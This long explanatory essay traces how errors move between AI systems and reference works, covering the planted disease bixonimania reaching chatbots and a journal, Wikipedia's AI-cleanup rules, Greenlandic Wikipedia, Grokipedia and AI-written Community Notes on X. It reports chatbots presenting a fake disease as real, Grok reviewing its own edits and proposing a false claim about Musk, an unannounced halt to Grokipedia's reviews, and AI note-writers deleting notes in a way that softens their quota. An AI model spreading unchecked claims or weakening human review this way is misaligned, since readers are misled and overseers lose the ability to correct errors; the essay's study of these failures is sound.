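The studies may have reached the chatbots later. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that one AI tool put the disease's prevalence at 1 in 90,000 people, a figure that appears in the first study's summary. This isn't conclusive, because one of the blog posts, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", may have given the same number.

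How people phrased their questions also mattered. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* notes that some answers came from asking about bixonimania by name. A search for an invented word can only return pages that use it, and at first the team had written all of those pages. Other answers came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, which plenty of sound medical pages cover.

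When Osmanovic Thunström described only her symptoms, the chatbots first suggested real conditions, conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested the invented disease, bixonimania, only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, cited by Qazinform, points to research in which AI systems were more likely to elaborate on false information when it looked like formal medical writing. That could explain why the studies of the invented disease influenced the chatbots, but not Copilot's first answer, which came when only informal posts existed. The more likely problem there is that Copilot didn't treat the lack of established medical sources as a reason for doubt.

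Tracing the claim to its origin would have helped at every stage. The first study cites the team's own blog, under the name "Bixonimania Research Foundation", and labels the entry a fictional reference. By the end of 2024, a search could have found two blog posts, two studies and a journal paper, but they amounted to a single source because all five depended on the same invention.

### Jokes in the text

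The team posted both studies on Preprints.org, where researchers share papers before peer review. The first was *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024). The server received it on 15 April and approved it ten days later. The second, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), appeared two days after submission. The disease and the authors are fictional, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser".

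A screener who read either preprint to the end would almost certainly have noticed the joke. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* states in its results section that "this entire paper is made up", and its acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. *Bixonimania* describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals" in its methods section and lists among its funders the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, praising the foundation's work in advanced trickery.

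Other clues required some knowledge to spot. Both preprints define blue light as wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are mostly green to red. The second sorts participants into Fitzpatrick skin types Q to Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI.

The server had filed the first preprint under computer science, so the person who screened it may not have known much about medicine, but noticing the mention of Starfleet Academy required no medical knowledge. Most likely, nobody read the whole text. A word search would also have helped, since each preprint describes its subject or participants as "made up" three times.

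### The paper in *Cureus*

In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, three dermatologists in India (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, a condition known as periorbital melanosis (POM). Their discussion presented the invented disease as real, stating that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and citing the second preprint.

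The *Cureus* paper also makes the claim stronger than the preprint did. The preprint's abstract at first described the link to blue light as a hypothesis, and it ended by calling for more research into the mechanism. The *Cureus* paper presents the link as fact and the research as already under way.

The abstract mentions skin types Q and Z but contains none of the plain admissions. The "made-up" participants and the joke funders appear later in the paper. Someone who read only the abstract, or an AI summary based on it, could have thought the study was real. According to the newsletter aicentral, Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who use AI tools to compile citations without checking them. That would fit this case, but so would careless reading without AI.

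The invented disease also fit the paper's data. Patients with mild dark circles reported an average of 3.1 hours of screen time a day, compared with 5.3 hours for those with moderate dark circles and 6.6 hours for those with severe ones. A disease caused by blue light could explain this pattern, which may have made the authors less inclined to question the disease.

Peer reviewers were unlikely to catch the error. Bixonimania appeared in one sentence of the discussion, and none of the paper's results depended on it. A careful reviewer who concentrated on the patients, measurements and statistics could have missed it. Catching it required a reviewer to question an unfamiliar disease or open the fourth of 13 references.

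Once the paper was published, however, that sentence carried the authority of a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the citation made language models treat the disease as more credible. She gave no before-and-after counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. If she is right, the loop was complete, and an invention that started on a blog was now reaching the chatbots again as medical literature.

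### Fabricated references

Some of the preprints' references were fabricated too. The first preprint cites a 2022 case study of bixonimania, and the second cites two 2023 articles with "bixonimania" in their titles, though the team didn't invent the disease until 2024. Anyone who looked these articles up would have found that they don't exist, even without medical knowledge.

Language models sometimes invent references in the same way, with plausible authors, titles and journals. Osmanovic Thunström says she has seen many reports of fake references in academic papers and that their number is growing exponentially, although she gives no figures. Fake references should be among the easiest AI errors to remove from research, because a program can look up each reference in a library database and flag those it can't find. Databases have gaps, particularly for old books and small journals, so a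 person would still have to check the flagged ones.

But such a program would have approved the reference in *Cureus*. The preprint was a real document at a working address, and the authors had copied its title correctly. A database lookup can't detect that the preprint's content was false.

Detecting that requires comparing the citing sentence with the full text of its source. A current language model could probably do this for bixonimania, because the preprint describes its participants as made up. A serious fraud would be much harder to detect, because a forger who left out the jokes and chose plausible numbers could produce a text that looks the same as an honest study to both people and models. A reviewer would need information from elsewhere, such as whether the university exists, whether its ethics board approved the trial, or whether any eye doctor has seen such a patient.

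### 693 days

When *Cureus* retracted the paper that cited the second preprint, the paper had been online for 488 days, the first preprint for 703 days, and the second for 693.

Editors don't seem to have caused much of this delay. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the journal acted promptly after *Nature* asked about the paper. The retraction notice cites the "presence of three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". *Nature* published its report on 7 April 2026, and Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint three days later. Both publishers could remove the false claim within days or weeks, but for nearly two years nobody who knew it was false got them to do so.

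This case was also unusually clear, because no one could argue that the disease might exist. When a dispute concerns data or statistics, editors normally ask the authors for an explanation and may wait for their university to investigate, which adds further delay.

The wait depends mostly on how many people read a paper carefully enough to notice a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people a year check a particular reference and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a fault. The first report then takes about a year on average, and there is a 13 per cent chance of no report within two years. With 200 such readers a year, the average wait drops to about five weeks.

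Before chatbots, a claim that spread widely usually brought more readers to its source. This gave scientific publishing some protection, because more people could report a faulty paper. AI answers weaken that protection by sending fewer readers to the source. If 10,000 people read a false claim in a search summary and 1 per cent of them click a link, as in the finding on AI summaries in Google search, at most about 100 will see the paper behind the claim and be able to report it.

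The damage from a two-year delay depends on how fast the loop runs. It took 205 days to get from the second preprint to the *Cureus* paper. At that pace, a 693-day delay spans about 3.4 cycles, and errors would nearly double with the invented growth factor of 1.2 per cycle. It took only four weeks to get from the first blog post to Copilot. At that pace, the same delay spans about 25 cycles, and errors would grow more than 90-fold. A retraction delay that is tolerable among journals could therefore be far too long for AI search.

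The false claim about bixonimania lasted a long time, but it doesn't seem to have grown like that in the literature. The public accounts identify one paper that drew on the two preprints, though Tangermann mentions "several", and they describe no later paper that took the disease from *Cureus*. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that other authors tried to cite it and reviewers stopped them, but she can't know. On this slim evidence, the growth factor among journals was modest and may have been below 1.

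But one planted claim can't establish a typical rate. Osmanovic Thunström promoted this one by building a fake university and spreading the word across several sites, and an accidental error wouldn't have that help. Selection also matters, because an invented disease that every chatbot ignored would probably not have made the news.

The 693-day delay is just as hard to generalise from. It may overstate how long such an obvious fake would normally last, because Osmanovic Thunström's team knew from the first day that the claim was false and could have ended the experiment sooner. An accidental error could easily last longer, because nobody knows the truth in advance and the text may contain no joke to give it away.

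### After the retraction

*Cureus* has retracted the paper and Preprints.org has taken down both preprints, so the formal record is now largely repaired. According to the withdrawal notice, the second preprint was removed for fabricated content. But the preprint's licence let anyone copy and redistribute it, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove those copies. Retraction also doesn't change the weights of a model trained on the text in 2025, so the model keeps whatever it learned.

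When *Cureus* withdrew the whole paper, it also withdrew measurements of 250 real patients that had nothing to do with the invented disease. That decision is defensible, since authors who cite a study they evidently haven't read may have been careless elsewhere. A correction deleting one sentence would also have removed the false claim, but readers would have learned less about how far to trust the rest.

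The chatbots' answers also improved, but the reason is unclear. In March 2026, before *Nature* published its report, ChatGPT answered that bixonimania was probably a made-up or fringe label. A few days later it described the disease as real. Around the same time, Perplexity called it an emerging disease. The word "emerging" also appears in the *Cureus* paper, but it is common enough in medicine that this could be a coincidence.

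After the hoax became public, Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles or sore, itchy eyes, and none of them mentioned bixonimania. That is weak evidence that the problem was fixed, because even in 2024 the disease came up only after a user had ruled out the common causes. Asking about bixonimania directly was a better test, and all three chatbots said the disease wasn't real.

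OpenAI and Google both said their newer models were better than the old ones. They may be right, but by then a search for bixonimania returned news stories about the hoax, so even an unimproved model could have found the right answer. Asking chatbots about the same disease again therefore can't show whether the models improved or whether the retraction had any effect. To find out whether chatbots have become more careful, someone would have to invent another disease and keep it out of the news.

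### The 40 million who weren't diagnosed

Accounts of the hoax soon included a false claim. Decisive Liberty's *AI is a TOOL, NOT the Truth* opens by stating that ChatGPT diagnosed 40 million people with the invented disease. Further down, the same article explains that 40 million is OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health every day. According to aicentral, the claim also appeared in a widely shared thread in May 2026, and the number has no specific connection to bixonimania.

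Like the nine-hour battery life, the number spread without the detail that gave it meaning. Even in its correction, aicentral wrongly states that peer reviewers at *Cureus* cited the preprints, when it was the paper that cited them.

No one knows how many people heard about the disease from a chatbot, or how many believed it. Gemini advised users to see an eye doctor, which would have protected most of those who took the answer seriously. The first preprint contained a more dangerous claim, that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis and that most patients recover after wearing glasses that filter blue light for two weeks. Someone with a real infection could have bought the glasses and waited. Only the chatbot companies could begin to find out whether anyone did, by searching their records of what people asked.

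## Encyclopedias edited by people and by machines

A reader who spotted the joke in the bixonimania papers could only write to the publisher and wait, but could have deleted a false sentence on Wikipedia within seconds. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year. Their corrections reach far beyond the site because developers train language models on Wikipedia articles and AI assistants cite them.

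Being able to delete text helps only where enough people can tell good text from bad. English Wikipedia has many such people, but the Greenlandic edition had almost none. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, lets the language model that writes its articles decide what to delete.

### How English Wikipedia catches AI-written text

In 2023 volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, which maintains a guide to the signs of machine writing and a noticeboard for suspicious contributions. Some signs are obvious, such as an article that opens with "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Checking references is a better test, because an editor who finds invented or irrelevant ones knows the text is unreliable, whoever wrote it.

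Software narrows the search for machine-written text. Since December 2025 a filter has flagged edits that look machine-written, and since September 2026 it has also flagged citations that may have come from an AI system. That month English Wikipedia also began to warn people who paste text from the major chatbots. The warning relies on data copied along with the text, so it won't appear if someone retypes the answer.

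The best-known measurement of how much AI text gets into Wikipedia predates these tools. Researchers at Princeton University examined about 3,000 articles created on English Wikipedia in August 2024 and estimated that about 5 per cent involved AI. Graphite put the AI share of new articles across the web at between 36 and 48 per cent at the time. The two methods differ, and the Princeton sample may lack articles that editors had already deleted, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites evidence that Wikipedia's AI share is growing.

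### Rules that save the checkers' time

Anyone can generate an article in a minute, while checking its references may take an hour. Several new rules reduce that imbalance.

| Date | Change on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Administrators may delete unreviewed AI-written pages without the usual discussion |
| 24 November 2025 | Editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch |
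| 20 March 2026 | The ban widens to generating or rewriting any article content, with two exceptions |
| By June 2026 | Editors may remove a known AI user's contributions without reviewing each one |

Wikipedia's usual deletion discussion takes seven days, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Under the August rule, an administrator can skip it if the page clearly shows that nobody read it through, for instance because it has invented references or a chatbot's remarks to its user. The argument for the rule in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* is that people who can quickly generate bogus articles are a problem if editors can't delete the articles just as quickly.

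The November guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, was very short, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Adair (2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed its replacement and overwhelmingly supported it. By then, the people dealing with complaints about language models had more than they could handle, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

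Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models still lets people ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. Writing style alone isn't enough reason to punish an editor, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. Accusers also need to check whether the text meets Wikipedia's content rules.

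Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content covers people who have repeatedly added AI text. Once editors have established that someone has done this, they may revert all of that person's edits that fit the same timing and pattern without reading each one. If the person was an article's only significant author, editors can propose deleting the whole article, and an administrator may delete it after five days if nobody objects. Anyone can restore the material, but they must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

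Suppose someone has made 300 such edits and each takes 20 minutes to check. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours, whereas an investigation based on 15 of them would take five. But editors would then also remove whatever was accurate in the other 285, much as *Cureus* withdrew its measurements of real patients along with the invented disease.

A careful user who rewrites a model's phrasing and cites real publications would get past all of these rules. This does little harm if the text is accurate. Inaccurate sources are a harder problem, because Wikipedia's editors check whether a publication supports a claim and don't test gadgets themselves. If a respected review gave the battery life as nine hours without mentioning the dimmed screen, the editors would accept that figure.

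### Greenlandic without Greenlanders

AI policies differ between Wikipedia's language editions, and small editions have few people to enforce any policy. Kenneth Wehr, a German who now teaches Greenlandic in Denmark, took over the Greenlandic edition around 2021 and began by deleting almost everything. Virtually all the articles came from people who didn't speak the language, and he noticed a growing number that seemed to come straight from machine translators. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Pam, 2025) relays Wehr's story from a September 2025 report in MIT Technology Review.

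Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes pages full of grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd facts, which looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. Letting anyone in the world edit the pages didn't help, because a person who can't read Greenlandic can't tell that a word is meaningless.

Wikimedia's Language Committee, which oversees the language editions, eventually accepted a proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. In its statement, reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee notes that the language has roughly 60,000 speakers but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. The committee blamed experimental Greenlandic translators at first and later AI tools such as Google Translate, whose output was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

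These pages can also make later translations worse. Translation models learn from whatever text their developers can find in a language. A few thousand bad articles would hardly matter in English, but Eurac Research points out that Wikipedia can be one of the main collections of Greenlandic text online. If half the pages a developer finds are bad machine translations from Wikipedia, the next model learns from as much nonsense as real Greenlandic. Non-speakers then paste that model's output into new articles.

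This last part of the loop is likely but unproven. The accounts of the Greenlandic case don't trace any particular mistake into a named translation model, and developers rarely publish complete lists of their training data. Closing the edition stops people from adding more bad pages but doesn't remove the copies developers have already downloaded.

A large amount of machine-written text doesn't always do this kind of damage. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that programs wrote more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions of Wikipedia. The first such program on Wikipedia put US census figures into a template to produce short articles about towns. A fluent speaker can check a template's wording once for thousands of articles, whereas machine translations can go wrong differently in every sentence, so somebody has to read them all. Templates don't guarantee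 good articles, though, and in the Egyptian Arabic edition one user generated more than a million articles of disputed quality.

People can cause the same problem without a machine. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote tens of thousands of pages for the Scots edition, largely in English with altered spellings, before a Reddit user drew attention to it in 2020. The Scots and Greenlandic editions both lacked fluent readers, but translation tools let far more people write in languages they don't speak.

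### Grok as writer and reviewer

Grokipedia started with roughly 885,000 articles and had more than six million by August 2026, not far short of English Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and picks their citations, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025). Readers can only suggest changes. They highlight a passage, summarise the change and optionally add new wording and sources, according to The Verge's *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*. Grok then accepts or rejects the suggestion and gives its reasons. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) contrasts this system with Wikipedia's, where contributors edit articles directly and can undo each other's changes.

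Musk considers Wikipedia politically biased and argues that a model can do better. According to Fortune (2025), he said that Grok examines a source such as a Wikipedia page, judges what is true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrites the page. Machine editing also has practical advantages. *Machines in the Margins* describes a shortage of volunteer time so severe that Wikipedia has limited the creation of new articles. Grok typically decided on a suggested edit in about three minutes. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) criticize Grokipedia but find many of its articles thorough and well structured.

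The method depends on Grok recognising its own mistakes. By early 2026 Grok was also submitting more than three quarters of the suggestions, according to figures from Columbia University's Tow Center reported in Columbia Journalism Review. It accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70 per cent of those from people, so it showed no obvious favouritism. But these rates don't show whether it accepted the right ones. On 31 January 2026 Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry a claim that the files on Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although the batch released a day earlier mentioned him several times.

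Some of Grok's suggestions appear to draw on trending topics and daily news on X, Musk's social network. These sources bring in information from outside the model, but popularity on X is a poor indicator of accuracy, and Grok still determines which claims to accept.

### What Grokipedia copied and what it cites

*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Grokipedia with English Wikipedia soon after Grokipedia's launch. Of the articles it collected, 56 per cent carried Wikipedia's licence and were, on average, 90 per cent similar to the originals. The rest were 77 per cent similar to their Wikipedia counterparts. Grokipedia's articles were much longer and cited twice as many sources, but a lower share of those sources were reliable. Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website, 42 times and InfoWars, a conspiracy website, 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither.

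In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta quotes a finding that nearly 22 per cent of Grokipedia's articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2 per cent of Wikipedia's. Such comparisons favour Wikipedia when they use its own editors' ratings of sources, as *What did Elon change?* partly does, because those editors avoid websites they have rated badly. The ratings also measure accuracy only indirectly, since a reliable newspaper can be wrong and a bad website can get a date right.

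DiResta did find an error in her own entry, which claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She says this never happened. Such errors can reach people who never visit Grokipedia, because AI systems cite it. In March 2026, Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, some 70 times as many.

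Because Grokipedia copied so much, an assistant that cites both encyclopedias may be citing the same text twice.

### Corrections that nobody reads

On 24 April 2026, Grok approved 12 suggestions for its entry on ChatGPT. Every later suggestion for that entry was still pending when DiResta and Robertson investigated in the summer. They examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggestions and found no decisions from the previous three months. The pending suggestions included updates from several readers who pointed out that SpaceX had gone public in June. To check for hidden edits, the researchers compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the article texts.

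Spam doesn't explain the halt. About 97 per cent of all suggestions were factual updates, and Grok had approved roughly three quarters of those before April. DiResta and Robertson don't know the reason for the halt, but xAI may have been shutting down the system deliberately, because Grok's own suggestions had stopped in stages between March and mid-April. Of the 13,002 suggestions waiting, readers had submitted only about 3,200 since the halt, at about 216 a week, so Grok must have left most of the backlog undecided while it was still reviewing other suggestions.

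These readers were Grokipedia's main external signal, and 13 of them had together made nearly 40,000 suggestions. After April, none of their suggestions led to corrections, however good their evidence was. Grok couldn't add new errors to frozen articles, but the old errors stayed, accurate statements went out of date, and other AI systems could still cite both.

The public record of earlier decisions had also become unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite on 14 March, many suggestions that Grok had accepted were listed as rejected because the passages they referred to no longer existed. This happened to nine of the ten earliest edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, even though the article seems to contain what they proposed. Anyone using the log to work out how often Grok accepts good corrections would now get the wrong answer.

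### The Brazilian aardvark

Circular sourcing is much older than Grokipedia. In July 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, added a name he had made up, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Eric Randall reported in The New Yorker in 2014 that the name had since appeared in the Independent, the Daily Mail and a book published by the University of Chicago Press. Wikipedia's article still contained the name and now cited a 2010 Telegraph article as evidence. The web comic xkcd coined the term "citogenesis" for this process in 2011.

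Wikipedia's volunteers could have deleted the nickname during those six years, but they had little reason to, because it was harmless and eventually had a newspaper reference. People who check a claim against a published source can miss this kind of error just as easily as a model can.

False information spreads much more slowly when people do the copying. The nickname Breves invented took about two years to come back as a newspaper citation, whereas Ray's false Google update reached AI search answers within a day. Wikipedia's public edit history also shows exactly when the nickname first appeared, so a suspicious reader can look for earlier uses and find none. This check is much harder on Grokipedia now that past decisions are mislabeled in its log.

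Copying between encyclopedias can preserve such an error. If Grok had copied the nickname before April 2026 and Wikipedia's editors had deleted it in May, the nickname would have remained on Grokipedia, where a journalist trying to confirm it could have found it.

### How many checkers an encyclopedia needs

A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

people needed = items per week × hours per item / hours each person gives per week

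English Wikipedia passed six million articles in January 2020 and seven million in May 2025, a net gain of about 510 a day. If 5 per cent of those involve AI, as in the Princeton sample, about 26 a day need a close look. For Grokipedia, DiResta and Robertson's figures imply that readers of the pages in their sample submitted about 3,600 suggestions a week before the halt. The table assumes that each checker gives three hours a week, and the checking times are guesses.

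| Text to check | Amount | Time per item | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New English Wikipedia articles that involve AI | 26 a day | 1 hour | 60 |
| All new English Wikipedia articles | 510 a day | 1 hour | 1,200 |
| Grokipedia readers' suggestions before the halt | 3,600 a week | 15 minutes | 300 |
| Grokipedia readers' suggestions after the halt | 216 a week | 15 minutes | 18 |
| Every Grokipedia article, once in a year | 6 million | 1 hour | 38,000 |

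Sixty people is very few for a site with almost a million editors a year. The true number is higher, since this leaves out articles that editors delete and AI text that people add to existing pages, but even ten times as many would seem manageable. One or two full-time xAI employees could have reviewed the suggestions that arrived after April. Checking everything that Grok has already written would be a far bigger job, and xAI can't expect readers to quickly check six million articles that it published before anyone had read them.

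The Greenlandic edition had too few people who could do the work at all. If a short article takes a fluent reader half an hour to check, a volunteer who gives three hours a week can check six. Someone with a translation tool can produce six in less than an hour. An edition that received 60 a week would need ten fluent volunteers, or one in every 6,000 speakers. The Greenlandic edition had attracted one or two in twenty years.

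The correction share also falls as more text arrives. Ten volunteers who can together check 60 articles a week cover all of them if 60 arrive, but only 10 per cent if 600 arrive. An edition can therefore drop below the level at which errors stay bounded even if no volunteers leave. English Wikipedia's newer rules counter this by reducing the time spent on each article. If an administrator can delete an obviously unreviewed article in three minutes instead of an hour, the same people can deal with 20 times as many. An article with plausible wording and real references still takes an hour, so the rules will save less time as AI writing becomes harder to recognise.

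## Community Notes written by AI and rated by people

Grok both writes and corrects Grokipedia's articles. X divides the work between AI and people in Community Notes, the short sourced corrections that appear under misleading posts. Language models, mostly versions of Grok, now write about half of the notes readers see, but only people can vote on whether X displays them.

### How X decides which notes to show

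Volunteers have written Community Notes since January 2021. Other volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If a note gets enough support, X displays it under the post for everyone. Ordinary readers don't see notes that raters clearly dislike, which X marks as not helpful, or notes that are still undecided.

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide. X therefore uses a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper that X staff wrote with academics, give the core of it:

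predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings. It has no data on raters' politics and calculates the viewpoint number from who has agreed with whom in the past. In practice, though, the number closely tracks the left-right political divide. X displays a note if its helpfulness value is high enough.

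In an invented example, 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. The average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoint is −1 for the left and +1 for the right.

| | Left raters who find it helpful | Right raters who find it helpful | All raters | Slant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 15% | 79% | −0.40 | 0.05 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.20 |

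For note A, the only values that fit both groups are a helpfulness of 0.05 and a slant of −0.40, since 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.95 and 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.40 = 0.15. Note A would win a majority vote, but note B has four times its helpfulness score. (The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.)

The Community Notes algorithm discounts any agreement between raters that their politics can explain. This gives the ratings some independence that a simple vote lacks, because people with the same politics often make the same mistakes. But the algorithm can't discount a mistake that both sides make, such as believing a wrong date because a respected newspaper printed it.

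The method also depends on honest raters. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), bad-faith raters could suppress helpful notes once they made up 5 to 19 per cent of raters, depending on how biased the honest raters were.

### One AI writer and half the notes

X has let outside developers connect AI writers to Community Notes since September 2025. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street Institute, counts 93 AI notes in that first month and 8,109 in February 2026. By May, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3 per cent of all displayed notes, according to the news site Indicator.

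Most of that output comes from one system, the Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how it works and how it performed in June 2026. They run both Community Notes and the Community Writer at Musk's company SpaceXAI, so they are reporting on their own product, though the code and ratings are public. The Community Writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed ones, while its notes received 22 per cent of all ratings. By those figures, it produced nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as other writers did.

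AI notes seem to add to human notes more than they replace them. The number of notes X displays per day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had no note proposed by a person and 30 per cent had none proposed by an AI writer. Miller and colleagues take the 42 per cent to mean that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it, but some of those posts may never have reached a volunteer who wanted to write about them.

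### A test on 50 notes, then a quota

A new AI writer starts by submitting notes that no rater sees, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and at least 98 per cent must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past ratings to predict whether raters will find that a note addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. At least 30 per cent of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of displayed notes, and no more than 30 per cent may score as low as the bottom twentieth.

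None of this tests accuracy, since a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the note. The test isn't very selective either. Of the 65 accounts that began it, 32 published notes, 28 dropped out or never published, and only five failed on ClaimOpinion.

The quota that follows is much stricter, because it depends on what human raters decide:

hit rate = (displayed notes − notes rated not helpful) / all notes

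X normally calculates this over the last 14 days, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings so that writers aren't penalized for choosing obscure posts.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Displayed minus unhelpful notes per day, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

A writer that doubles its hit rate from 10 to 20 per cent can publish ten times as many notes. If its record gets worse, the limit falls just as steeply. A writer can publish only five notes a day if three of its last five verdicts are negative, and only two a day if eight of its last ten are. It also can't publish more than five times its recent daily average.

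Human writers face no such quota, and most would do badly under it. Among human notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, X displays 10.4 per cent and raters find 9.0 per cent unhelpful. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a hit rate of 1.4 per cent, which would limit an AI writer to the minimum of five notes a day.

The quota addresses the problem that overwhelmed the Greenlandic Wikipedia, where text arrived faster than people could check it. On X, an AI writer can publish more notes only while raters approve of its existing ones. In terms of the simple error model, human ratings both remove bad notes and reduce the number of new ones.

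X also hides every note until raters approve it, so a shortage of raters leaves misleading posts uncorrected but doesn't show readers unchecked notes. On Grokipedia, by contrast, the unchecked text was already public when the reviews stopped.

AI notes can still spread without raters' approval. In October 2025 an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note on an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston, claiming that the footage was from 2017. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the video was new and raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread anyway. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them and later deleted it. In other cases the safeguard worked, and raters rejected AI notes that called Donald Trump a private citizen or assumed that his presidency had ended in 2021.

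AI writers can also withdraw a note before its status is decided. A deleted note still counts in the total, but X doesn't subtract it as it would a note rated not helpful, so deletion lowers the hit rate less. The Community Writer checks its ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three ratings. This saves raters time, but it means a note can be deleted on the basis of three people's ratings and a prediction.

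### AI and human notes on the same posts

The best outside test is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). The two MIT researchers ran their own AI writer on X for three months from November 2025. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Volunteers had written 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 people gave 108,169 ratings in all. The study is independent of X's own writer, but Li and Bakker were not entirely disinterested, because they had built the system they were testing and had both worked on the 2025 paper with X staff.

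X displayed 13.07 per cent of the AI notes and 18.02 per cent of the human ones. This comparison puts AI writers at a disadvantage, because they could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write at once. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the algorithm lowers the score of a note with few ratings.

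Li and Bakker therefore compared notes with similar exposure in several ways.

| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| AI and human notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Recalculated from people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

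Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. The figures in the last row are so low because few ratings remain once everyone else's are excluded. None of these comparisons is perfect. Requiring 30 ratings, for example, removes 58 per cent of the AI notes but only 36 per cent of the human ones, and the remaining notes may not be typical of either group.

Individual raters liked the AI notes somewhat better. Politically neutral raters found an average of 90 per cent of them helpful, compared with 77 per cent of the human notes, and left-leaning and right-leaning raters also favoured the AI notes. When the same person rated both kinds of note on one post, 71 per cent of the comparisons were ties, and the rater preferred the AI note in 54 per cent of the rest. So this AI writer's notes were about as likely to appear as human ones when both had equal exposure, and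 raters were less likely to find them unhelpful.

R Street Institute's result looks much more favourable to AI, but the choice of posts could account for most of the apparent advantage. In the seven months to March 2026, X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones. The human figure covers all the notes people write, including those on obscure posts that hardly anyone rates. On the posts that Li and Bakker's writer chose, X also displayed 18 per cent of human notes.

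### Rater time

Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI writers might overload the raters, discourage human writers, make all notes sound alike and produce persuasive notes that are wrong.

Raters were already short of time. A note needs about ten ratings before X can display it and about five before it can count as not helpful. Miller and colleagues report that 54 per cent of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings in June 2026. The R Street Institute found that 71.5 per cent of AI notes and 79.5 per cent of human notes were still undecided.

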